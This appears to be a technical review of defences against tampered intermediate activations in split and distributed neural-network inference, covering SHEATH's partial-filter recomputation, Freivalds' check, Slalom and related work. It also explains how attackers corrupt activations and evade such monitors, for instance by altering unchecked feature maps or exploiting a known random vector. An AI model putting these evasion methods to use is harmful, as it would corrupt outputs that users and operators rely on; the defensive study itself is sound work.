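# Detecting and repairing tampered activations inside a neural network without retraining it

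## How a network's intermediate layers can be tampered with

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a sequence of steps called layers. Each layer takes in a set of numbers, combines them with weights fixed during training, and passes a new set of numbers, called its activations, to the next layer. Activations exist only while the network runs. An attacker who alters them can change the answer without changing the weights or the input, so inspecting the stored model afterwards would not reveal the tampering.

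A defence against such tampering usually starts with a monitor, an added component that classifies activations as genuine or tampered. Some defences also attempt recovery, replacing suspect activations with estimates of the correct ones. The defended network is called the protected model, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

### A small network as a chain of functions

In *SHEATH*, Asif, Kazmi and colleagues built EdgeCNN, a network small enough to follow layer by layer, which sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. EdgeCNN is a convolutional network, which detects patterns with filters, or small grids of weights. A convolutional layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into the matching cell of a new grid, called a feature map. The map has high values where the image contains the pattern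 the filter responds to. EdgeCNN has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, a pooling layer that shrinks the maps by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a third convolutional layer (Conv3) of 64 filters, and two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Conv3 therefore produces 64 feature maps, one per filter.

In symbols, let h₀ = x be the input and let layer i be a function fᵢ. Its activations are hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁), and a network of n layers computes y = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₁(x) …)). An attacker at layer i replaces hᵢ with hᵢ + δ. The later layers carry on as usual from the false value:

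y′ = fₙ(… fᵢ₊₁(hᵢ + δ) …)

This form covers any change, since δ is the difference between the values sent and the correct ones. Flipping the sign of an activation gives δ = −2hᵢ for that entry, and resending an old result gives δ = (old result) − hᵢ.

Without tampering, EdgeCNN classified 98.87% of its test images correctly. Asif and colleagues then added random noise to 65% of the values leaving Conv3, with a standard deviation half that of the values themselves, and accuracy fell to 18.43%. Flipping the signs of 95% of the values reduced it to 4.23%, which is worse than guessing among ten digits. Both attacks change most of a layer's values, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed would keep δ smaller. Neither attack changes the weights. *Security Analysis of Capsule Network Inference using Horizontal Collaboration* (2021) had already demonstrated an attack that changed one layer's feature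 maps without altering any of the model's parameters.

### Where activations leave a trusted device

When a whole network runs on one machine, an attacker needs access to that machine's memory to add δ to an activation. Splitting the network across several machines makes the attack easier, because activations then travel between machines as messages or come from hardware that somebody else controls.

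In split computing, a weak device such as a camera runs a network's early layers (the Head) and a server runs the rest (the Tail). The layer after which activations pass from one device to the other is the split point. The divided model gives the same output as the undivided one unless someone changes the weights (*Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, 2025), but an attacker can tamper with activations on the link between the devices. Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, consider an attacker on that link who knows neither the network nor the split point. The attacker first collects passing activations and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The attacker then encodes a genuine set of activations, mixes the code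 with a target code, and sends on the decoded result. With the image classifier VGG19 split at layer 20, a mix containing 20% of the target caused misclassification in 48.91% of cases, and a mix containing 40% caused it in 91.48%.

In horizontal collaboration, small devices share the network among themselves without a server. In the set-up of Asif and colleagues, each device runs one layer and forwards its output to the next. The devices might be a fleet of drones that join and leave as they become available, so the defender cannot be sure that all of them are trustworthy. The defender assumes that a trusted node will compute its share correctly, while an untrusted node may be compromised. *How Secure is Distributed Convolutional Neural Network on IoT Edge Devices?* (2020) gave an early account of how malicious code on an untrusted node could work. A trigger activates only intermittently,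 to avoid attention, and a payload then corrupts the outgoing feature maps, for example by swapping the largest and smallest values.

Activations can also come from several participants who each hold part of the data. In *CoPur*, every participant sends an embedding, the vector of activations computed by its own network, to a fusion centre, which combines them into one prediction. A compromised participant sends arbitrary values or nothing. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that must approve or decline a card payment within a strict time limit, using its own records and an embedding from a payment provider that has data on the customer's device and habits. The bank pays per query and cannot see how the provider computed the embedding. When the provider tampered with its own data and local network, the accuracy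 of the joint prediction dropped by 34.49% on average.

Cars that share what they perceive run the same risk. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which each vehicle encodes its sensor readings as a bird's-eye-view feature map, aligns it with the receiving car's coordinates and transmits it. The receiver fuses all the maps and then detects objects. A compromised car sends F + δ instead of its true map F, with the size of δ limited so that the change isn't obvious. *GLST* assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the shared model but cannot see the honest cars' private feature maps. It treats channel security as a separate matter, though encryption would not help much here because the compromised car is a legitimate sender. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) also counts faulty vehicles among the sources of misleading features, so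 the corruption need not be deliberate.

Finally, a large language model may be too big for any one participant's hardware. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' machines, each holding a run of consecutive layers. The user's computer keeps only the parts that turn tokens (pieces of words) into vectors and back, which make up under 3% of the weights in the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. The machines send each other activations, which are small. For a model the size of GPT-3, the activations for one token are 12,288 numbers, or 24 KiB. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system of this type with better scheduling. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a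 simpler arrangement, with one trusted local device and one untrusted cloud server.

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill), then produces its answer one token at a time (decoding). Each machine caches intermediate results, called keys and values, and uses them to process later tokens. A false activation for a single token therefore leaves false entries in the caches of machines further down the chain, and these entries can affect every later token.

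Borzunov and colleagues warn that once a system pays volunteers for work, a volunteer with no interest in changing the answer may still return made-up outputs to collect the reward without doing the calculation. Petals can compare hashes to confirm that the user and the next server received the same activations, but the same wrong activations sent to both would pass that test. Signatures establish who sent the values, but not whether the sender computed them properly. *VeriLLM* (2025) therefore treats the signed activations at each boundary as a record for later verification.

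### Injected changes, doctored inputs and faulty hardware

Three sources of corruption can give the receiver a feature map that leads to a wrong answer. They differ in what the attacker controls and in whether a correct value exists to compare against.

An injected perturbation is a change made directly to activations, at a layer or between layers. The attacker controls hᵢ, but any trusted machine that has the genuine hᵢ₋₁ and the layer's weights can compute the correct reference value, fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁).

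In an input-borne perturbation, the attacker controls only the input x. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, simulate an attacker who knows the Head completely but can only query the Tail. The attacker runs an image through the Head, measures the overall size of the resulting feature map, works out how each pixel affects that size, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. The attacker then submits the new feature map to the Tail and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. Every layer computes correctly during the attack. The right activations are those the original image would have produced, but the server never received that image.

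Hardware faults can corrupt a calculation without an attacker, through ageing, manufacturing variation or environmental conditions. If nothing reports the error, the result is called silent data corruption. Graphics processors divide large matrix products into tiles and distribute them across many computing units, so one faulty unit can damage several tiles in a similar pattern. As with an injected change, a correct value exists for comparison, but if the fault is permanent, repeating the calculation on the same unit may reproduce the error.

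Recomputing a layer's output exposes an activation that was changed directly, but it reproduces the effect of a doctored input. Take a layer with one input and one output, f(v) = max(0, 2v − 1). The true input is 3, so the correct activation is 5. If a compromised node reports 9, a trusted machine recomputes f(3) = 5, finds a discrepancy of 4, and can send on the correct value. If the attacker instead changes the input from 3 to 5, an honest node reports f(5) = 9, the trusted machine also gets 9, and the check passes. Without correction, the next layer receives 9 in both cases. A monitor for doctored inputs therefore needs another signal, such as activations that are unusual compared with clean ones.

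The right response also depends on the cause. Esposito and colleagues recommend self-tests and maintenance for a fault, and rejecting or discounting the input for an attack on the sensor, so they train a classifier to tell the two apart. For an injected change, it makes sense to restore the activations or stop relying on the node.

These distinctions are somewhat less clear in real systems. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the payment provider alters both its data and its local network, and a record of the data made in advance would expose the altered input too. So whether a reference exists depends partly on what someone recorded beforehand. The reference may also be inexact. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, note that two honest runs of a language model on different hardware may give different results. Radio links also add noise. In tests by Yousefi and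 Debroy, noise they rated severe changed the values but lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. A monitor must tolerate such differences, so a careful attacker can hide some changes within that tolerance.

### What "without retraining" allows

The usual way to harden a network is adversarial training, which continues training it on deliberately perturbed examples until it handles them correctly. The methods covered here do not retrain the protected network, but they may add modules and train those offline, before the system goes into service. Asif and colleagues, for instance, train a small recovery network on feature maps saved from the protected model. Yousefi and Debroy train their monitor on activations gathered during an initial period that they assume is free of attacks. If that data included tampered activations, the monitor would learn to treat them as normal.

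A defender may still need the network's weights even without retraining it. Recomputing a layer requires a copy of at least some of its filters, although a monitor that checks the statistics of activations can work without one.

Users have practical reasons to avoid retraining. In horizontal collaboration, nobody knows in advance which layer an attacker will reach, so retraining would have to prepare every node for tampered feature maps. Asif and colleagues consider this too demanding for small devices, and add that the perturbations used in training may not resemble those that occur in deployment. The model may also belong to someone else. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) addresses "closed" systems, where the user cannot access the parameters and retraining the Head is not feasible.

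### Measuring detection and recovery

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 inferences, of which an attacker has tampered with 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate, is the share of tampered cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision, which Huang and colleagues call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that were tampered with. Here it is 90 of 189, or 48%, so more than half the alarms are false. The F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 62%. Detection accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.9%, slightly below the 99% that a monitor would score if it never flagged anything.

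A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends heavily on how common attacks are. Researchers often test on roughly equal numbers of tampered and clean cases, so their figures can overstate the precision a monitor would have where attacks are rare. One of the detectors that Yousefi and Debroy tested on VGG19 had a detection rate of 94.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% on a clean channel. With equal numbers of tampered and clean cases, those rates would give a precision above 99%. With noise on the channel, the detection rate was 95.8% and the false-positive rate 30.1%, and they report a precision of 77.8%. If only one inference in a hundred were tampered with, the noisy-channel rates would give a precision of about 3%.

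Lin and Zhang show that in a network that pays its workers, whether auditing can work depends on both the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Let p be the chance that a job is audited, and E the unpaid earnings a worker forfeits if an audit finds cheating. Cheating that gains g is unprofitable if p·d·E ≥ g. An honest worker loses an average of p·f·E per job to false alarms, and will stay only if that is at most some share ε of the pay r. Both conditions can hold only if f/d ≤ ε·r/g. With a tolerance of 1%, a gain equal to the pay and a detection rate of 90%, the false-positive rate must not exceed 0.9%. Auditing more often does not help, because it raises the cheat's expected loss and the honest worker's in the same proportion.

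Most monitors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An AUROC of 0.9 means that one such pair in ten is ranked in the wrong order. AUROC does not measure how many attacks the monitor would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%, which operators often need to know.

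Accuracy after recovery is the share of inputs that the protected model classifies correctly once the repaired activations have passed through the remaining layers. It needs to be compared with the accuracy without tampering and the accuracy under attack without repair. For EdgeCNN, these were 98.87% and, in the noise test above, 18.43%. Studies tend to call both accuracy after recovery and detection accuracy simply "accuracy", so the two are easy to confuse.

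Overhead is the time, memory or energy that monitoring and recovery add to an inference. Esposito and colleagues estimate delay by counting extra operations, while Asif and colleagues time their code on an ordinary Intel processor that simulates the small devices, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable. For a method that recomputes activations, the natural baseline is the overhead of rerunning the whole suspect layer on a trusted machine.

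## Recomputing a few filters and predicting the rest

Recomputing a whole layer on a trusted machine would expose any injected change, but if a small device could do this, there would be little reason to send the layer to another device. SHEATH (Secure Horizontal Edge with Adversarial Threat Handling), a defence for horizontal collaboration that Asif and colleagues published in 2025, recomputes only a few of the layer's filters as a check. If the check fails, a small trained network estimates the rest of the layer's output and the inference continues. SHEATH repairs the activations instead of removing the suspect device because removal would halt the inference and force the operator to redeploy the model.

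### One inference, step by step

SHEATH runs on a trusted node placed directly after the untrusted one. Suppose the untrusted node runs Conv3, the EdgeCNN layer with 64 filters.

1. The trusted node obtains the input to Conv3 from the node before it, which must also be trustworthy.
2. The untrusted node computes its 64 feature maps and sends them to the trusted node.
3. The trusted node runs PseudoNet, a copy of Conv3 that keeps only some of the filters, say five, with their original weights. This gives five correct maps.
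4. A comparator calculates the mean squared error between these five maps and the matching five from the untrusted node.
5. If the error is zero, the trusted node forwards all 64 received maps unchanged.
6. If the error is above zero, a module called Recover predicts the other 59 maps from the five correct ones. The trusted node puts all 64 in their original order and forwards them.

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences. If pⱼ is a value that PseudoNet computed, cⱼ the matching value from the untrusted node, and N the number of values compared, then

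MSE = (1/N) Σⱼ (pⱼ − cⱼ)²

The method compares the maps value by value, so an attacker can't evade it by keeping their mean and standard deviation roughly unchanged, although that works against some statistical monitors.

Asif and colleagues choose the number of filters before deployment. They build a PseudoNet with one filter, then two, and so on up to the full layer. At each step they measure detection accuracy A and the amount of computation C, and they keep the number of filters that gives the highest value of A − λC, where λ is the weight given to computation. The result depends on the attacks used to measure A. If a few filters can easily catch those attacks, the procedure will select only a few.

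They also train Recover in advance, searching for the number of layers and filters that gives the lowest prediction error. Prediction can work because the maps in a layer share much of their content. Choi, Cohen and Bajić (2020), in *Back-and-Forth prediction for deep tensor compression*, had used this overlap to save bandwidth. They split the object detector YOLO-v3 at a layer with 256 maps, sent only some of the maps to the server, and used a small trained network to help restore the rest, without changing the detector's weights. With 64 maps, the detector's accuracy score was 55.26%, compared with 55.85% for the undivided model, and with 128 maps there was no loss. SHEATH works from a much smaller share, 5 of 64 maps, though on easier tasks.

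The server in that system had to estimate the layer's input before it could apply the layer's filters. A trusted node running SHEATH already has the true input, so it could compute the missing maps exactly if it had the other 59 filters. Predicting them may not take less computation. For two larger networks, Asif and colleagues used recovery modules with two convolutional layers, the first with 32 to 96 filters and the second with one filter for each missing map. A similar module for EdgeCNN would have 59 filters in its second layer, each combining at least 32 maps. The 59 missing filters of Conv3 also combine 32 maps each, so if the filters are the same size, the second layer alone would take at least as many multiplications as computing the missing maps exactly. In the timings Asif and colleagues report, recovery is slower than recomputing the layer. Prediction therefore makes most sense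 when the trusted node does not hold the remaining weights, which is possible because SHEATH does not require the node to know the whole model.

### How many filters detection needs

Asif and colleagues tested detection on EdgeCNN, LeNet (an early digit-recognition network), and two small image classifiers from the VGG family, MiniVGGNet and VGG10. The images included handwritten digits, clothing, fruit, everyday objects and German traffic signs. The attacks were random (Gaussian) noise and sign inversion. A laptop simulated all the nodes.

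Their bar chart gives the following detection accuracies. The accompanying text lists the five-filter results for EdgeCNN and MiniVGGNet as three-filter results.

| Network | 1 filter | 3 filters | 5 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.62% | 99.98% | 100% |
| EdgeCNN | 95.13% | 98.91% | 99.87% |
| MiniVGGNet | 89.83% | 98.45% | 99.89% |

Detection accuracy includes the clean cases, so it makes misses look rarer than they were. With one filter, the monitor raised no false alarms on any of the three networks but missed 150 tampered cases on EdgeCNN, 42 on LeNet and 370 on MiniVGGNet. When a monitor gives only yes-or-no verdicts and raises no false alarms, its AUROC equals (1 + d)/2, where d is the detection rate. Asif and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.925 for EdgeCNN, which implies that one filter caught 85% of the tampered cases, ten percentage points below the detection accuracy. On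 traffic signs, MiniVGGNet with one filter had a detection accuracy of 95.34% and an F1-score of 87.98%. If that test also had no false alarms, the monitor missed about a fifth of the tampered cases. With five filters, it missed 3.3% as many as with one.

Since the monitor counts any difference above zero as tampering, it fails only when every changed value lies outside the recomputed maps. This becomes less likely as more values change. On EdgeCNN, detection accuracy was 96.60% with weak noise on 1% of a layer's values and 99.98% with the same noise on 5%. For sign inversion, it was 94.52% and 99.48%. Accuracy may be lower for sign inversion because reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, and feature maps in deep layers contain many zeros.

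### What recovery restores

The table shows EdgeCNN's accuracy under attack, both without SHEATH and with SHEATH recomputing five maps and predicting the other 59. For comparison, EdgeCNN's accuracy without tampering is 98.87%.

| Attack | Without SHEATH | With SHEATH |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on 65% of values, standard deviation 10% | 85.49% | 97.55% |
| Noise on 65% of values, standard deviation 50% | 18.43% | 97.55% |
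| Noise on 65% of values, standard deviation 90% | 12.51% | 97.55% |
| Signs of 75% of values inverted | 10.39% | 97.36% |
| Signs of 85% of values inverted | 6.26% | 97.36% |
| Signs of 95% of values inverted | 4.23% | 97.36% |

Accuracy after recovery does not depend on how strong the noise is, because the trusted node discards everything the untrusted node sent once the monitor raises an alarm. The 64 maps that go forward depend only on the true input, the five recomputed filters and the trained recovery module, so the type of attack should not cause the small gap between 97.55% and 97.36%. Asif and colleagues do not explain the gap, but it could come from using two separately trained recovery modules.

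The 97.55% accuracy measures how well 59 maps can be predicted from five, and it is 1.32 percentage points below that of the untampered network. This loss occurs whenever the monitor raises an alarm, including a false one. On other networks, the loss varied with the size of the module. As the number of filters in the first recovery layer rose from 32 to 96, the loss fell from 2.52 to 1.97 points on MiniVGGNet and from 6.03 to 0.69 points on VGG10.

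### When the attacker changes only a few maps

The noise in these experiments fell on random positions across all 64 maps, so almost any choice of filters had a good chance of including a changed value. An attacker who controls the node can instead alter only a few maps. Asif and colleagues do not calculate how often SHEATH would catch this, but it can be worked out by counting.

Suppose a layer has n maps, the attacker alters m of them, and the trusted node recomputes k filters chosen at random. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k filters from n. In C(n−m,k) of them, all k filters belong to untouched maps and the check passes. With a threshold of zero and exact arithmetic, the chance of detection is therefore

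P = 1 − C(n−m,k) / C(n,k)

For a layer with 64 filters, this gives:

| Maps altered | 1 filter checked | 3 checked | 5 checked | 10 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| 13 | 20.3% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 91.6% |
| 32 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 97.4% | 99.96% |

Recomputing five of the 64 filters almost always catches an attacker who alters half the maps but usually misses one who alters a single map. To catch a change to one map with 95% probability, the trusted node would have to recompute 61 filters, which takes almost as much computation as recomputing all 64.

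*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar calculation for customers who audit a provider's training or inference. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks of work and the customer checks 1% of them, or ten blocks, the chance of detection is about 65%. Checking ten filters in a 64-filter layer with six altered maps gives nearly the same chance, 66%. The chance of detection depends mainly on the number of checks and the share of pieces altered, and hardly at all on the total number of pieces. Sampling is therefore more efficient in a wide layer, where ten filters are a smaller part of the work.

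Altering one map can be enough to change a network's answer. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a network misclassified an image after a random hardware error, assuming that each error corrupts a single value in a single map. Most such errors had no effect, but some maps were much more sensitive than others. On average, 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs. These results probably understate the danger from an attacker, who can choose both the map and the size of the change, although a very large value would be easier for other kinds of monitor to detect.

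### Why the choice of filters should be secret

The formula assumes that the attacker doesn't know which filters the trusted node will recompute. In SHEATH's threat model, an attacker who compromises a node has access to all of its layer's inputs, outputs and weights. An attacker who also knows which five filters are in PseudoNet can compute those five maps correctly and alter the other 59. The error is then exactly zero, so the trusted node forwards the altered maps, even though detection would be almost certain if the attacker didn't know the filters.

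Mahmoud and colleagues ranked a network's feature maps by sensitivity, duplicated the filters that produce the most sensitive ones, and compared the two copies' outputs. This made the image classifier SqueezeNet ten times as resilient to hardware errors for 30% more computation. The choice of filters didn't need to be secret, because hardware errors don't depend on which filters are checked. An intelligent attacker, however, could work out the ranking from the same kind of measurements and tamper with the unguarded maps.

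A secret choice that never changes is also weak. With five fixed filters, an attacker who alters one map has a 92.2% chance of picking an unchecked one and can then keep altering it undetected. If the trusted node draws five new filters for each inference, the attacker faces a 7.8% risk of detection every time, and the chance of at least one alarm passes 95% after 37 tampered inferences. The attacker will probably have corrupted some answers by then, so changing the filters is more useful for identifying a bad node than for protecting any single result. An attacker who can see when alarms occur could also identify a fixed set by altering one map at a time, which would not work against a changing set.

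The recovery module makes such changes difficult because Asif and colleagues train it to predict 59 particular maps from five particular others. If the trusted node recomputes five different filters, the module receives inputs it was not trained on, and it predicts some maps that the node already has. There are 7,624,512 ways to choose five filters from 64, far too many to train a separate module for each. Choi and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. They selected the maps in advance, by measuring which ones correlated best with the layer's input, and trained a separate predictor for each number of maps they tried. This selection method also conflicts with random sampling, since the maps that best predict the others are always the same.

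One recovery module might be able to serve many choices of filters if it received a mask marking which maps are available. *Towards Loss-Resilient Image Coding for Unstable Satellite Networks* (2025) describes an image decoder that receives a similar mask for the channels that arrived. A small two-layer network processes the mask, and the decoder combines the result with the surviving data. Nobody has shown that this would work with only five maps out of 64. Training with random gaps was not enough without the mask.

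Methods that need no training are less promising here. *CALTeC* (Dhondea, Cohen and Bajić, 2021) repairs feature maps after a network connection has dropped some of the data. To fill a gap in one map, it takes a neighbouring strip that did arrive, finds the other map whose values in that strip correlate best with it, and fits a linear relation between the two. It then applies that relation to the second map to fill the gap. Without any training, CALTeC gave similar accuracy to an earlier method from the same research group that needed hours of training for each layer. But it needs part of the damaged map to have arrived intact. When a whole map is missing, CALTeC sets it to zero, and SHEATH discards 59 whole maps at once.

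A defender could also use separate filters for recovery and detection. The trusted node would always recompute the same five filters to supply the recovery module, plus a few others, drawn afresh for each inference, to catch tampering. Recovery would work even if the attacker knew the fixed five, because the attacker cannot influence maps that the trusted node computes itself. However, the node would need the weights of every filter it might draw. If it stored all 64, it could respond to an alarm by recomputing the layer exactly and would not need to predict anything.

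### Trustworthy inputs and the order of nodes

PseudoNet gives correct maps only if its input is correct. Suppose nodes e₁ to e₄ each run one layer, and SHEATH runs on e₄ to check e₃. If e₂ is compromised, it can send false activations to both e₃ and the monitor. If e₃ then computes its layer correctly, its maps will match PseudoNet's exactly and the false result will pass, as it would in a check by recomputation. If SHEATH does raise an alarm, the recovery module will predict the missing maps from five that are also wrong.

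SHEATH can protect several compromised nodes if each has a trusted node directly after it. Asif and colleagues tested this on EdgeCNN by attacking Conv1 and Conv3 together, with a separate copy of SHEATH for each. They acknowledge that it may fail when two compromised nodes are adjacent, and suggest assigning the layers so that no two untrusted nodes are consecutive. If every untrusted node in a chain needs its own trusted successor, at least half the nodes must be trusted. Yet they also write that most nodes in these networks are inherently untrustworthy, and they leave it to other methods, such as monitoring a device's past behaviour, to decide which ones to trust. Keeping the right order could be difficult where devices come and go during operation.

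The trusted node could, in principle, check a pair of untrusted nodes by starting from the last trustworthy activations before them. But each filter in a convolutional layer normally takes all the previous layer's maps as input. To recompute even one filter of the second node's layer, the trusted node would have to recompute the first node's entire layer, which removes most of the saving in computation. The same problem arises when a single untrusted node runs two layers, a case that Asif and colleagues say SHEATH can handle.

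### Identical arithmetic on every device

The threshold is zero because PseudoNet and the original layer produced exactly the same values in a test without an attack, with both running on the same laptop. On separate devices, a monitor with a zero threshold would flag every rounding difference as an attack. Asif and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 preprint that "some variation is expected" in real use, and in the journal version they propose thresholds that adapt to the data but don't test them. The absence of false alarms in their results is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a network of real devices.

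Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, had already found that a fixed convolutional network with a fixed input gave inconsistent results across 75 platforms, and sometimes even on the same platform. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a similar test on devices closer to those SHEATH is meant for, using four Raspberry Pi computers with three different processor designs. When all four ran a small image classifier with the same type of software routine, their outputs were bit-identical on all 1,000 test images. Switching to another library of routines on one device changed the output for every image, although no predicted class changed. A monitor comparing those outputs with a zero threshold would have raised 1,000 false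 alarms, and recovery would have replaced 1,000 correct results with slightly worse ones.

Running the same software everywhere may solve the problem on some devices. Another solution is to convert the network to 8-bit integers, as many small devices already do to save time and memory. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. After converting their networks, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got identical outputs from every combination of device and library they tested. They also compared a Raspberry Pi 4 with a Raspberry Pi 5 on two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. All final outputs matched, as did every intermediate value in a sample of 50 images, so a zero threshold would work there. However, the conversion itself changed the predicted class on 8.0% of images for MobileNetV2 and 6.8% for ResNet50V2. Some Intel-type processors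 also clip intermediate sums, which can bring the differences back.

A defender who cannot guarantee identical arithmetic has to tolerate small errors. *TAO* (2025) describes a system that accepts a result if each operation in the network stays within its own tolerance. If SHEATH used a positive threshold, the choice of error measure would matter, because the mean squared error dilutes a change concentrated in one place. With 500 values to compare, a threshold of 0.01 would let an attacker shift one of them by 2.2. Checking the largest single difference as well would catch such a shift.

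Noise on the connection would require a larger tolerance than rounding does. Asif and colleagues assume that connections between nodes are secure and work normally, while Yousefi and Debroy found that interference can make clean activations overlap substantially with tampered ones. In their tests, even severe noise lowered VGG19's accuracy less than half as much as SHEATH lowers EdgeCNN's by replacing its maps. On a noisy link, a monitor that triggers recovery at every mismatch could therefore reduce accuracy more than the noise does.

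## Checking a layer's arithmetic with checksums and random audits

SHEATH can miss a change to any map that the trusted node does not recompute. Another kind of check covers every value in a layer, and for a convolutional layer it takes little more computation than recomputing a single filter. It works because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and verifying a matrix product takes much less work than computing one.

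A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to give Y = XW, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A convolutional layer can be written the same way, with each row of X holding the values under the filter at one position and each column of W holding one filter. Each column of Y is then a feature map.

### Freivalds' check

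Suppose an untrusted device returns Y and claims that it equals XW. In a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier draws a random vector r, with one number for each column of Y, and tests whether

Yr = X(Wr)

Multiplying W by r first reduces computation because Wr is a single vector, so the verifier never multiplies two matrices. If Y is correct and the arithmetic is exact, the two sides are equal for every r.

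A wrong Y rarely passes the check. Let D = Y − XW be the error, and suppose its entry dᵢⱼ is not zero. Entry i of Dr is then dᵢⱼrⱼ plus terms that do not involve rⱼ. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of rⱼ makes this sum zero. If the verifier draws each entry of r from a set S of equally likely values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the check k times with fresh vectors lowers this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ. The bound is the same whether the attacker changed one entry or all of them.

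If X is 100×512 and W is 512×512, computing Y takes 100 × 512 × 512 = 26,214,400 multiplications. If the verifier has already stored Wr, the check takes 51,200 multiplications for Yr and 51,200 for X(Wr). That is 102,400 in total, 256 times fewer than computing Y. Computing Wr takes another 262,144, but the verifier can do this once and reuse the result because the weights stay fixed.

The verifier needs the true X and either the weights or a trusted copy of Wr. A provider who wants to keep the weights secret might publish only a cryptographic commitment to them, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor cannot compute Wr from the commitment alone.

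### Slalom: linear layers outside, nonlinear layers inside

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) builds a defence on this check. Its trusted party is an enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operating system cannot alter the code or data inside. Enclaves are slow, and the one used in *Slalom* had at most 128 MB of protected memory, so *Slalom* gives the heavy computation to an untrusted graphics processor (GPU) in the same machine.

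1. Before the system goes into service, the enclave draws a secret r and stores Wr for each linear layer.
2. For each layer, the enclave sends the input X to the GPU, which returns Y.
3. The enclave tests whether Yr = X(Wr) and stops the inference if the two sides differ.
4. The enclave applies the nonlinear function itself and uses the result as the next layer's input.

Freivalds' check works only for linear operations, so Slalom computes the nonlinear ones inside the enclave. This adds little work for the enclave in a convolutional network. In VGG16, nonlinear operations account for about 1.5% of the computation. Computing them in the enclave also gives it a verified input for every layer, whereas SHEATH depends on the node before the untrusted one being honest.

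To make the arithmetic exact, Tramèr and Boneh converted weights and activations to integers and calculated modulo a prime just below 2²⁴, which lowered accuracy by less than 0.5%. They ran the check twice per layer, drawing random entries from about a million possible values. For a 50-layer network, the chance that any wrong result would pass was below 1 in 22 billion. VGG16 ran up to 20.3 times faster than it did entirely inside the enclave, partly because the stored vectors took up 36 MB, compared with 550 MB for the full weights. MobileNet, which is designed to do little computation per layer, ran 3.6 to 6.4 times faster.

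For a convolutional layer, Wr is a single filter, a random mixture of all the layer's filters. On EdgeCNN's Conv3, a trusted node could run this mixed filter over the input, mix the 64 received maps in the same proportions, and compare the results. SHEATH's check with one filter takes a similar amount of computation but catches a change to a single map only 1.6% of the time, while the mixed filter would almost always catch it. The mixed-filter check doesn't reveal the correct maps, though. Slalom aborts when a check fails. To continue instead, a trusted device would have to recompute the layer, which requires the full weights.

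### Keeping the random vector secret

The check fails if the attacker knows r in advance. If r = (3, 5), adding (5, −3) to any row of Y leaves Yr unchanged, because 3·5 − 5·3 = 0. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a strict safeguard in which the verifier freezes the claimed product before drawing the random vector.

Slalom draws the vector r beforehand and reuses it, so its security depends on the enclave keeping r hidden. Tramèr and Boneh calculate that n checks with the same vector raise the chance of a wrong result passing by at most a factor of n. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, object that the stored secret leaks information over repeated queries. An enclave can limit the damage by drawing a new vector from time to time, but it must then compute Wr again.

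### Extending the check to language models

When a language model produces one token at a time, X has only one row. Multiplying a 1×512 input by a 512×512 weight matrix takes 262,144 multiplications, and computing Wr takes the same number. The check therefore saves computation only if the verifier stores Wr for reuse and keeps r secret.

Merbaum and colleagues avoid the secret by using a vector r that is mostly zeros, which makes the combination quick to compute afresh each time. On its own, such a vector has the same weakness as checking a few filters. With t nonzero entries and m outputs, it misses a single wrong output with probability 1 − t/m. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns the outputs into a longer list in which one wrong output changes many entries. Checking a few random entries is then enough to expose the error. The method needs an encoded copy of the weights,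 which anyone can compute in advance and verify because the code and the weights are public.

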